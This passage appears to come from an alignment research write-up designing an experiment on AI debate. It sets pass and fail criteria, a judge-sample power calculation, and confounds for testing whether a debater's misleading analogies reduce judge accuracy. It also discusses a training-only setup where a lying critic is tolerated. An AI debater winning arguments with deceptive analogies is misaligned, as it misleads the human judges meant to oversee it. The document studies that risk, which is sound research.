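The designer should decide before the experiment how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable. The example here is five percentage points, which would be far too many where a wrong verdict could be dangerous.

| Outcome | Result with replies and safeguards in place |
|---|---|
| Pass | The 95% interval rules out a loss of more than 5 points when only the misleading side uses an analogy. Judges accept sound analogies as often as before. Both results hold in several training runs that started with debaters using analogies. |
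| Fail | The whole interval lies beyond a 5-point loss, or the safeguard makes judges reject so many sound analogies that overall accuracy drops by more than 5 points. |
| No answer | The interval includes losses both smaller and larger than 5 points, or the test never gave analogies a fair chance to work. |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that analogies are harmless. Showing that takes many more judges than detecting a large harm. With 130 judges per group, an experiment that found no difference would still be compatible with a 12-point loss. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss if there is truly no loss, each group needs about 1,570 judges, and more if the effect varies between questions.

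A precise estimate can still leave the question unanswered. If judges are close to guessing even when neither side uses an analogy, a misleading analogy can't lower their accuracy much. If the truthful debater never understood the mistake in the analogy, the experiment has tested its knowledge of physics instead of the judge's response to a good reply. And if trained debaters use no analogies because they never tried any during training, the result doesn't show whether analogies would have worked.

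A developer who uses debate only for training needs a different standard. Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic after training and keep only the model's first answer, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies as long as the answers are right. By that standard, a critic that wins with false analogies would be a failure only if it made the answers worse. To test for this, the developer would have to train some models with critics that are allowed to use analogies and others with critics that aren't, then compare the accuracy of the models' answers on new questions.
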